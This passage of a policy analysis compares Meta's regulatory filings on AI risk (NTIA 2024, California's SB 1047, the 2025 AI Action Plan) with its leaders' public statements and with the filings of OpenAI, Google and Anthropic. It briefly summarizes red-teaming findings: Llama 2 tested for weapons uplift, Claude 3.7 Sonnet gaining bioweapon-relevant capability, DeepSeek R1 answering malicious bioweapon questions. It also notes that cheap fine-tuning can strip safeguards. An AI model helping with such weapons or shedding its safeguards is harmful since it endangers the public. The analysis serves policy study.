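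Meta reported testing whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. About 350 people had attacked the model in search of weaknesses. For future models, the company had hired outside specialists, mainly in chemical and biological risks, to check for the kind of catastrophe that its most famous scientist seldom mentioned. Meta did not include test results in the filing.

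### Computing power, hard law and legislation

The executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. NTIA asked whether a threshold like this would remain useful. Meta said it would not, because the computing power used to train a model did not correspond to its ability to cause new kinds of harm, and because people could fine-tune smaller models to do dangerous things with far less computing power.

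Meta's released models were far below the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues reported that training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. Even at the chip's peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is under 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or less than a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Meta must have been concerned about models it had yet to release.

The agency partly agreed with the objection, noting that the number of parameters was a poor guide to what a model could do and that people could make a fake video on a personal computer. But a threshold based on computing power has a practical advantage, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Meta's point about fine-tuning is also awkward for a company that publishes weights, since fine-tuning is cheap only because somebody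 else has paid for the training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices, which a person who downloads the model does not have to pay.

Meta argued more broadly that governments should not yet write binding rules for the technology. It wrote that policy should not "fossilize in hard law obligations based on technology itself" and should focus on how people use models. LeCun had told the Senate much the same. Meta thought it premature to require particular tests, because researchers did not agree on how to measure most of the risks and the tests would soon be out of date. It compared the American approach favourably with that of the European Union, which it accused of regulating the technology before understanding it.

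At the end of the filing, Meta made seven recommendations for the US government:

1. Keep restrictions on open models to a minimum.
2. Concentrate on the responsible development of all models, open or closed, and weigh the benefits of open ones against identifiable marginal risks.
3. Fund the work that Biden's order had begun, particularly the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
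4. Speed up the institute's work and have it cooperate with similar institutes abroad.
5. Support bipartisan AI legislation that creates common national standards.
6. Make responsible open source a central part of foreign and trade policy.
7. Protect American companies from foreign governments that discriminate against them or force them to hand over their technology.

Elsewhere in the filing it urged NIST to standardise the way developers describe threats and test for them.

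Recommendation 5 can be reconciled with the warning against hard law because Meta wanted the legislation to concentrate on developing standards, drawing on the White House commitments, work by federal agencies, academics and industry, and existing standards bodies. Congress could direct NIST by law to write standards without requiring any company to follow them. Meta also wanted a federal law to avoid "a fragmented regulatory environment across the U.S.," a reason that had little to do with safety. It did not ask Congress to override state laws, though that would be the surest way to prevent fragmentation.

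Meta came closer to asking for duties in two places, though neither duty would have limited the release of weights. It said all developers of foundation models should have the same minimum obligations to identify and address privacy risks. It also said governments using AI for decisions about benefits or law enforcement should meet a higher standard of risk assessment and give people a means of redress.

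Meta had a fair point about the state of testing in 2024, since a law that named a particular benchmark could have been obsolete within a year. But lawmakers can require developers to test their models and publish the results while leaving NIST to choose and update the tests, an option Meta did not address. Meta opposed hard law "at this time" without saying what evidence, or what degree of agreement on standards, would justify it later.

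### The agency's conclusion

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. Its press summary (NTIA, 2024) limited that advice to "currently available systems". The agency had considered restricting release, promoting it, and monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond. It chose the third because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. Nextgov, in *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), quoted the agency as saying that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if officials could predict perfectly how models would improve.

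Meta got the result it most wanted, along with a marginal-risk test and more work on standards. But NTIA went further than Meta on several points. It wanted the government to require audits of some closed models where it had the authority, decide which models developers should test before publishing their weights, and set thresholds for each risk that would prompt officials to consider action, including restrictions on future models. Meta had not proposed a way to decide when to move beyond voluntary standards, and these thresholds would have provided one. The agency also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

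It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to Meta. Commenters generally supported the marginal-risk approach, and many other organisations favoured open release. After returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, so the mandate behind the consultation did not last long.

### The filing beside LeCun's public statements

Meta itself said that hostile groups were likely to use open weights, that developers could not take back weights once released, and that some models were too risky to release. It treated weapons of mass destruction as a risk to test for and did not claim that its models could help anyone build them. It did not mention extinction or loss of control, even though the executive order's definition had covered models that evade human control. It asked for no binding duty that would affect a model's release, and it resisted restrictions, mandatory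 tests and the computing power threshold.

Meta's filing describes more danger than LeCun did in public, whereas critics say that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic describe more danger in public than in their companies' filings. Meta's filing goes further than LeCun only on misuse. He mainly dismissed the risk of machines taking over, and the filing neither supports nor contradicts him on that.

Meta probably discussed these risks because the agency asked about them. The agency's questions covered hostile states, public health and the recall of weights, and a company that ignored them would have looked evasive. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan a year later, in much more open terms, Meta's response contained almost no language about safety. So if officials had asked about biological weapons, a reference to them in a filing by OpenAI or Anthropic is weak evidence of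 its leaders' fears, because Meta wrote about them too.

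## Zuckerberg's 2024 open-source letter and Meta's opposition to California's SB 1047

On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA advised against restricting open weights, Mark Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* to coincide with the release of Llama 3.1. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* rated it a little behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but far ahead of any other model that people could download. The California Senate had already voted 32 to 1 for SB 1047, a bill that would put legal duties on the makers of still larger models. Meta had written to oppose the bill four weeks before the essay came out.

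### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial interest in releasing its models openly. He wrote that Apple's rules for apps on its phones had long constrained Meta's products, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that he expected competition to be so intense that keeping any one model secret would soon lose its value. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* reported a further reason from industry analysts, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon can run their models cheaply on their own cloud services, whereas Meta needs other companies' clouds to host Llama.

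Zuckerberg separated unintended harms from AI from intended ones. Unintended harms ranged from bad medical advice to a system copying itself or pursuing a goal at humanity's expense. He put most fears about AI in this group, including most of the catastrophic ones, and thought open models were safer here because many more people could examine them. The argument holds for faults that examination can find. Access to the weights lets outsiders run more experiments, but nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its parameters.

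Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day deliberately use AI to devise new kinds of harm. He argued that a balance of power would keep them in check, with larger institutions using stronger systems to stop them, as Meta's own systems catch people who abuse its social networks.

Zuckerberg's comparison with social networks is weak because Meta owns the networks. Anyone who attacks Facebook users through Facebook needs an account, which Meta can inspect and close. Someone making a pathogen needs no such account, so Bengio's reply to LeCun about attackers who prepare in secret applies to Zuckerberg too. The critics' case is harder to make for software because, as Understanding AI pointed out, models able to carry out cyberattacks would also be useful for auditing systems and might help defenders more. But somebody still has to install each fix, and an attacker only needs to find a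 victim who hasn't. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore fairly good for fraud and much hacking, but poor for biology.

He also thought that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them. He wrote that models are easy to steal because they fit on a thumb drive, so a closed industry would leave the best models with a few large firms and foreign spies, while American start-ups and universities went without. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that if California's bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers did take the lead in open models during 2025, even though the bill never became law. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese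 military had adapted an early Llama model for military use.

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not release a model if there were a qualitative change in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. Asked what sort of change he had in mind, he said that whether Meta could mitigate a model's behavior mattered more than the behavior itself. That is a reasonable test, but he did not name a measurement that would trigger it or an outsider who could apply it. He returned to the condition in 2025.

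Zuckerberg acknowledged larger dangers than LeCun did, but he described them as future risks and presented the worst of them as other people's worries. He did not call for binding rules, and he argued against any policy of closing models.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill targeted "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Wiener amended the text several times, and Meta wrote its letter about an earlier version than the one legislators passed at the end of August.

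In that final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The largest Llama 3.1 model had used 3.8 × 10²⁵, so Meta would have owed nothing for it. For a covered model, the developer had to:

1. Before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety plan, publishing a redacted copy.
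2. Before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
3. Withhold the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.
4. After release, report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and file a yearly statement of compliance. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

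SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion is close to the marginal-risk test Meta had urged NTIA to use.

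The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If that compute cost $100 million, the first fine could be at most $10 million, but damages had no such cap.

### Responsibility for modified copies

The bill applied the same rules to open and closed models, but its provisions on derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions, burdened open models far more, because developers cannot control how others fine-tune published weights (train them further on new data). According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the 16 May version let a person alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over the developer's liability. In July the bill still required developers to give "reasonable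 assurance" about derivatives. Understanding AI concluded that developers might be able to comply only by not publishing their weights.

In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. He also made fine-tuners responsible for the result only if they spent at least $10 million. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described this as an exemption for people who spend less. The exemption didn't help Meta, because the original developer would still be responsible for the cheaper modifications, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, explained in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

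The bill as passed is unclear on this point. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that covers only a narrow range of expensive projects and omits the cheap ones that can remove safeguards. A court might have read it as Mowshowitz did, and the developer's safety plan had to address later modifications in any case. But Meta's lawyers could not have been sure what the bill would require of the company.

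The bill's shutdown requirement caused a separate dispute. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers would have to shut down all derivative models but could not do so once strangers had downloaded them. The final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Mowshowitz saw this as a special exemption for open models and found it worrying, because nobody could shut down a published model if that ever became necessary.

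### Meta's letter

Meta sent its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom's staff and key lawmakers on 25 June 2024 (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*). Rob Sherman, Meta's vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, signed it. The company had not spoken out on state AI regulation before. For months, it and Google had mostly let trade groups speak for them.

Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In the passages that reporters quoted, he took no position on any particular catastrophic risk and described only harms from the bill, which he said would deter innovation in California, undermine small businesses and discourage open release.

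He rejected the testing requirement because there were "no existing benchmarks" for the tests the bill called for. Researchers did disagree about how to measure these risks, but the objection was overstated. Each developer would have designed its own tests, and Meta had told NTIA that it already tested Llama 2 for help with weapons. Wiener said he was only holding large companies to the testing they had publicly promised. His reply was partly fair, but a company may reasonably promise to run tests when it will decide for itself whether it has kept the promise, and still reject a legal duty that a court will interpret after a disaster.

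Sherman also rejected liability for what other people did with a model. He complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and, as quoted in Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, "disproportionate obligations on model developers". This was his better argument, and organisations that were not defending Llama shared it. In a letter dated 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face warned that parts of the bill would directly harm researchers and small businesses that depended on open-source technology.

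As an alternative, Sherman pointed to work already under way between industry and governments to choose benchmarks and testing frameworks. This matched Meta's request to NTIA for federal standards, and it imposed no obligations on anyone. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google all said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections. Those protections would have applied whether or not a company published its weights. In its letter, Meta therefore opposed the bill's main rules and requested no binding rule.

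### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same bill

OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August to oppose the bill, mainly on the ground that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that everyone would prefer a federal law but that Congress had essentially no chance of passing one soon. According to a summary by the reference site Longterm Wiki, Wiener noted that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. OpenAI's position was friendlier to regulation in principle than Meta's, but no more helpful to California. OpenAI also departed further than Meta from its chief executive's statements, because Altman had asked senators for licensing a year earlier.

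Anthropic negotiated over the bill, and on 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, proposed changes in a letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. He wanted the state to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes rather than enforce rules before any harm, the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported. Anthropic also wanted to drop a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators removed the agency and limited the civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its requests had weakened the bill, and The Nation (2024) noted that Anthropic, like Meta, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed it. Still, Anthropic accepted binding duties on its own future models.

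### LeCun's campaign and the veto

LeCun attacked the bill on X throughout the summer. He wrote that rules on AI research rested on an "illusion" of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks he called delusional, and that Meta would be fine but start-ups would die. A start-up would have had no obligations under the bill unless it spent over $100 million on training a model or over $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one. The bill could still have hurt smaller start-ups indirectly, because they build on models that companies like Meta publish, and Meta might have stopped publishing them. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both supported the bill.

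Sherman had told Wiener that Meta shared his goals, but in the same months Meta's chief AI scientist was telling the public that the fear behind those goals was an illusion. The company's official document on the bill was milder than the scientist's public statements, as the 2023 Senate testimony had been.

On 29 September Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Longterm Wiki ranks among the most significant state attempts to regulate AI safety. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto it. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Meta had made similar complaints to NTIA about computing thresholds and regulating the technology instead of its uses. But Newsom also wrote that California should not wait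 for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act without Congress.

### Small risk or open release?

Meta attributed its opposition to SB 1047 to concern about open release. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times in August that the company was "aligned" with Wiener's goals but worried about innovation, "particularly on open source". Zuckerberg had conceded that future models might let individuals cause new kinds of harm, and Meta's staff were testing for some of these harms. Neither the concession nor the testing would have been necessary if Meta had considered the risk negligible.

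Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controlled, relaxed the standard of care and excluded information available elsewhere, but Meta stayed opposed and declined to discuss the August amendments. The other companies' positions also don't match how they released their models. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* lists Google and OpenAI, which sold access to their leading models, as opponents alongside Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI as a supporter, although xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model that March. Leaders' beliefs about AI risk match the companies' positions slightly better. Musk and Amodei had both warned of extinction, and xAI backed the bill while Amodei's Anthropic came round to it. But Altman at OpenAI and Hassabis at Google had also warned of extinction, and their companies opposed the bill.

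The two explanations are also connected, because the burden of liability depends on the risk. Suppose Meta thought there was a one in 10,000 chance that its carelessness with a model would lead to $500 million of damage. The expected cost would be $50,000, which is trivial compared with $100 million for training. Even a disaster a hundred times larger would raise it only to $5 million. If Meta's executives agreed with LeCun, they should have expected this part of the bill to cost them little. Meta would still have faced the cost of audits and the chance that a court would blame it wrongly. According to Understanding AI, that chance alone would lead cautious lawyers to advise against publishing.

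Meta probably objected to binding duties on developers in general, and open release made the objection stronger. It had told NTIA in March that it opposed binding law on the technology itself, and its complaint about missing benchmarks would have applied equally to a closed model. If Meta thought the risk was low, that would explain why it saw no need to propose a different rule. Open release would be the better explanation if Meta had offered to accept audits and incident reports in return for not being responsible for modified copies. Press accounts of its lobbying mention no such offer, and McKinley called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

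## Four companies' filings on the US AI Action Plan, March 2025

Within six months of the SB 1047 veto, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered the same White House notice, with the same deadline. Their letters on SB 1047 are harder to compare because the companies wrote them on different dates about different drafts of the bill.

### The White House's request

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information on 6 February, with replies due by 15 March. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates government research on computing, handled the responses and published 10,068 of them. According to its page *Comments Received in Response to*, the plan would define the policies needed to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily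 burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

NTIA had asked about specific dangers in 2024, but OSTP let respondents choose their own subjects. The administration had already made its preferences clear. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's review of the filings, *America crafts an AI action plan*, cited the remark.

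A company that did not mention catastrophe in its March 2025 filing may have left it out because raising the subject unprompted carried some political risk. The dangers that companies did mention are therefore better evidence of their concerns than the ones they left out.

### Meta's requests

Meta gave Platformer a copy of its filing, most of which argued for open-weight models. Meta wrote that these models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It said export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds, and would embed authoritarian values in the technology. DeepSeek had startled American investors that January with R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download.

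An export control normally lets a company keep selling at home. But a developer could comply with a control on published weights only by not publishing them, because people abroad can download any file that is public in the United States. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. Meta was therefore defending an existing exemption.

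Meta's argument is plausible up to a point. If American companies stopped publishing strong models, developers in other countries would probably build on Chinese ones. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy that compared many of the filings, found the same worry in comments from several Washington think tanks. But one of them, the Center for a New American Security, also proposed that the United States release modified versions of Chinese open models with the hidden censorship removed. If engineers can do that, a developer's values, including the democratic values in Llama, are not very firmly embedded in a model that anyone can retrain.

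Meta's argument also has no obvious limit. It would count against restricting an American model that helped people make pathogens, because a Chinese company could publish a model that did the same. Platformer noted that Meta didn't mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

*What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, a summary by the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports that Meta also urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure, easier to customise and better for national security work. The argument has some merit, since an agency can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending secret documents to a supplier.

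Meta also wanted an executive order stating that training AI on public data is fair use, which in American copyright law permits some copying without a licence. Authors were suing Meta at the time over its use of their books to train Llama. An order would have had limited effect on that case, because courts decide what copyright law means. Meta also warned that differing state rules would raise the cost of compliance and stifle innovation.

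None of the requests in these two accounts would have placed a duty on developers. In the passages Platformer quoted, the danger Meta described was a Chinese victory, not what a model might help a criminal or terrorist do.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all raised the possibility that AI could help people make weapons or attack computer networks. They disagreed about what the government should do to find out whether it can.

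OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership between the government and AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies could have their models tested on secure federal premises and would receive classified intelligence about threats, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The government would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding the most advanced models.

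Companies that joined the voluntary scheme would get easier access to government contracts, protection from some liability and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. OpenAI was offering cooperation in exchange for relief from binding law. It did not say what should happen if a test found a dangerous capability, and because the scheme was voluntary, the company could presumably release the model anyway. This fits poorly with the filing's earlier principle that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't".

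Google's position on testing was less specific. Just Security groups Google with two think tanks that wanted private developers and the intelligence agencies to jointly evaluate threats, including espionage and weapons of mass destruction.

The first recommendation in Anthropic's filing (2025) was testing. The company began by describing powerful AI, its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work by themselves for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. It expected that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It then reported, unusually for a company asking a government for favourable policy, that its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

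Anthropic had also tested DeepSeek's R1. It judged that the model had no capabilities that directly threatened national security, but found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. From this, Anthropic argued that the government needed to be able to evaluate any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It asked the administration to:

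1. Preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements with companies.
2. Direct NIST to develop national security evaluations and a protocol for running them.
3. Provide the classified computing facilities that such tests need.
4. Hire a team with expertise in both AI and national security.

These are requests for public services. Anthropic came closest to asking for a binding rule on itself when it wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. The government would first have to build the capacity to gather that evidence.

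Anthropic did not define "critical" or say who would decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Its footnote to the sentence cites *The case for targeted regulation*, an October 2024 essay in which the company urged governments to act within eighteen months. Four months later, writing to an administration hostile to regulation, Anthropic made the rule depend on evidence that officials had not yet collected. Still, neither OpenAI's filing nor the published accounts of Meta's and Google's filings include even a conditional duty to test.

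OpenAI wrote nothing about loss of control. Anthropic approached the subject in the last of its recommendations on laboratory security, which proposed a study of what requirements might become appropriate to keep sufficient control of "highly agentic models", meaning models that take actions by themselves. A reader unfamiliar with Amodei's public warnings would be unlikely to guess from that line that he considers human extinction possible. Anthropic cited his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mainly about the good that AI could do.

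### Chips and model weights

The filings differ most clearly on whether the government should restrict exports of model weights. Meta opposed any export controls on open models. OpenAI wrote that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models. Anthropic recommended restrictions on "certain model weights".

Each company's position matches the way it releases models. A control on weights could have ended Meta's strategy of releasing them, while Anthropic already kept its own weights secret and had strong reason to stop others from obtaining them. Anthropic's position also matches its stated worry about misuse, so this disagreement cannot show whether that worry or commercial interest mattered more.

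Anthropic went furthest on chips as well. It wanted the government to restrict exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing limits. It argued that countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The diffusion rule let buyers in a middle tier of countries order up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without review. Anthropic suggested lowering that number. It also wanted more money for the agency that enforces the export controls.

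OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power they could buy. It also wanted to keep strict controls on China. Google, which rents out computing power around the world, warned against "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to Just Security.

A fairer test of a company's willingness to accept binding rules is whether it asked for any that would limit its own conduct, not how many it proposed. Anthropic would rank highest on a simple count because export controls are binding rules, but the chip controls it proposed would bind chip makers, cloud providers and foreign buyers. They would also slow Chinese competitors, which benefits every American developer. The main part of Anthropic's filing that meets the fairer test is its conditional sentence on testing.

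### State laws, liability and copyright

OpenAI's first proposal was preemption of state law. It counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and asked for relief from those on frontier model security. Its only example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that overriding state law would require an act of Congress.

OpenAI argued that state laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is reasonable for models that people download from abroad, since a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek. It is a weaker argument against SB 1047 in particular, because most of that bill's duties concerned tests and safety plans that OpenAI had publicly promised to carry out anyway. The company gave no estimate of how much those duties would have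 slowed it down.

Google also supported preemption. In the passage Just Security quotes, it wanted a single national framework for frontier models, "focused on protecting national security", but did not describe the duties it would contain. Just Security's list of organisations that explicitly backed preemption includes Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, but not Anthropic.

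Google was more concerned than the others about liability. It argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users" and should instead give customers documentation about how they trained a model. Platformer gave the example of someone using a future version of Gemini, Google's main model, to create a new pathogen. Meta had made much the same complaint about SB 1047, and with better reason, since Google runs Gemini on its own servers and can monitor requests and block users.

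Google also resisted mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets. It wrote that publishing too much about a model could give malicious people a "roadmap" for getting around its safeguards. That is true of some technical details, but it would not apply to much of what legislators had wanted to know, such as whether a company had tested if a model could help with weapons.

Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* that Google and OpenAI both asked the government to protect AI developers' access to copyrighted material. OpenAI made the most dramatic claim, that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese companies could use such material freely and American ones could not. Platformer's reviewer found it absurd that paying for licences would immediately make America lose the race.

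OpenAI proposed one clear duty for AI companies, unrelated to dangerous capabilities. It suggested "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities", so that each state could develop research suited to its industries.

Much of the rest was about faster construction and wider use of AI. Anthropic, which warned most explicitly about biological weapons, also wanted the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, so that AI could help with it. OpenAI proposed a law on the scale of the 1956 highways act to build power lines, fibre and gas pipelines.

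### Counting words

Platformer reported that the word "safety" did not appear in Meta's filing, appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's, and appeared in Anthropic's only in references to the AI Safety Institute. A year earlier, however, Meta had told NTIA that an open approach led to "better, safer products".

The figure for OpenAI is too low. The word "safety" occurs three times, once in the name of the institute and twice in a bullet point about international standards, where OpenAI hoped that regulators abroad would adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". None of the three refers to a dangerous model, so the error does not affect Platformer's point, but it is a reason for some caution about the exact counts for Meta and Google. Anthropic's filing also has the word in a footnote, in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by scientists led by Bengio.

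Counts of other words need just as much care. OpenAI used "risk" or "risks" 15 times:

| What OpenAI's "risk" refers to | Uses |
|---|---|
| Dangers from advanced AI models in general | 3 |
| Reliance on DeepSeek's models | 2 |
| Theft of intellectual property, diversion of chips and related security problems | 6 |
| State laws that slow innovation | 1 |
| Supply chains for data-centre equipment | 1 |
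| Threats to "pro-innovation principles" in copyright | 1 |
| The name of a federal programme for approving software | 1 |

The word "security" appears about 40 times in OpenAI's filing, about half the time in the phrase "national security". OpenAI used the word when discussing rules for government software, guarding data centres abroad, and a waiver that would let companies build power plants faster. Only about three uses refer to dangers from an advanced model.

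In the national security section of Anthropic's filing, "security" appears about 30 times and "risk" eight times. Four of the uses of "risk" concern what AI systems might do or help people do, and the other four concern smuggled chips and stolen models. These counts are similar to OpenAI's, but Anthropic told the government that its own model was getting better at supporting biological weapons work, and OpenAI reported nothing comparable.

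Platformer's category for Anthropic also obscures the most alarming sentence in the filing, which is about biological weapons. The word "safety" appears in that sentence only because Anthropic named the American and British institutes that had helped it check the finding. Platformer recognised that Anthropic was expressing its concerns in other terms, and compared the company to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter.

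The language of national security also suits some dangers better than others. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen model weights all involve an enemy, so a company can describe them fully in that language. A model that pursues aims its makers did not intend has no foreign government behind it, which may be one reason why loss of control got so little space. If so, Anthropic's choice of language affected the substance of its filing as well as the tone.

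### Dangers, requests and objections

The table lists each company's main positions. The third column includes voluntary schemes, marked as such, because OpenAI offered one in place of binding rules.

| Company | Danger named | Rule requested | Rule resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chinese open models setting the world's standard and spreading authoritarian values | An executive order on fair use; no duty on developers reported | Export controls and other limits on open models; differing state rules |
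| OpenAI | China overtaking the United States; Chinese state control of DeepSeek; cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Voluntary testing; federal preemption; strict chip controls on China; computing power for universities | State rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047 |
| Google | Espionage and weapons of mass destruction | A national framework for frontier models that overrides state law | Liability for users' misuse; disclosure of trade secrets; chip rules that burden cloud providers |
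| Anthropic | AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks; theft of models | Tighter export controls on chips and some weights; mandatory testing if evidence shows critical risks | Slow permits for power plants and data centres |

In the second column, Meta is the only one of the four companies not on record as naming a harm that people might do with AI models, other than the spread of China's influence. In the columns on rules, OpenAI and Google are much closer to Meta than to Anthropic. OpenAI's filing has a gap of the second kind, because OpenAI named weapons of mass destruction as a concern and then asked that companies' cooperation be voluntary.

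### The AI Alliance's comment

The AI Alliance (2025), a group Meta had launched with IBM, also submitted a comment. The group stated that the comment did not necessarily represent any particular member, but its main points matched Meta's. It opposed export controls on open models, arguing that they would hurt American companies without stopping hostile countries from developing their own AI. It wanted federal purchasing rules to favour open models where feasible, and it supported a law to make the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource permanent, so that researchers without much money could use powerful computers and data.

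The Alliance also advised the government to keep enough expertise to work with industry on national security risks, to invest in joint testing facilities, and to keep improving the methods researchers use to evaluate models and describe threats. Neither Platformer nor PYMNTS reported such advice from Meta. The request resembles Meta's 2024 call for common standards, and neither would impose a duty on developers. But it shows that a group defending open release could mention dangerous capabilities in March 2025 without weakening its case.

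The Alliance and OpenAI each used the word "safety" three times. The Alliance used it once in describing its aims, once in the name of a testing tool, and once in discussing the sharing of healthcare data.

### The finished plan and the autumn request

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It encouraged American companies to develop open-weight models, which was what Meta had wanted most. The next day, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the announcement "incredibly important", according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and infrastructure but said strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development were still crucial.

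The plan also instructed OSTP to ask the public which federal rules were holding AI back. In late September, the office published a request in the Federal Register for responses by 27 October. It asked people to identify specific laws and regulations that hindered AI, and to suggest waivers, exemptions, clearer guidance or changes in the law. It gave medical devices and self-driving vehicles as examples of fields where existing rules assumed that a human was in charge. The office wrote that the country could not realise the benefits of AI "through complete de-regulation".

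OSTP received 793 comments, and it is unclear whether Meta sent one. Any comment from Meta would be a poor guide to its views on catastrophic risk, because the office had asked for obstacles to remove. The request would also have given Meta little reason to raise its main concern again, since no US federal rule stopped it from publishing Llama's weights.

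## Personal superintelligence and the EU code of practice, 2025
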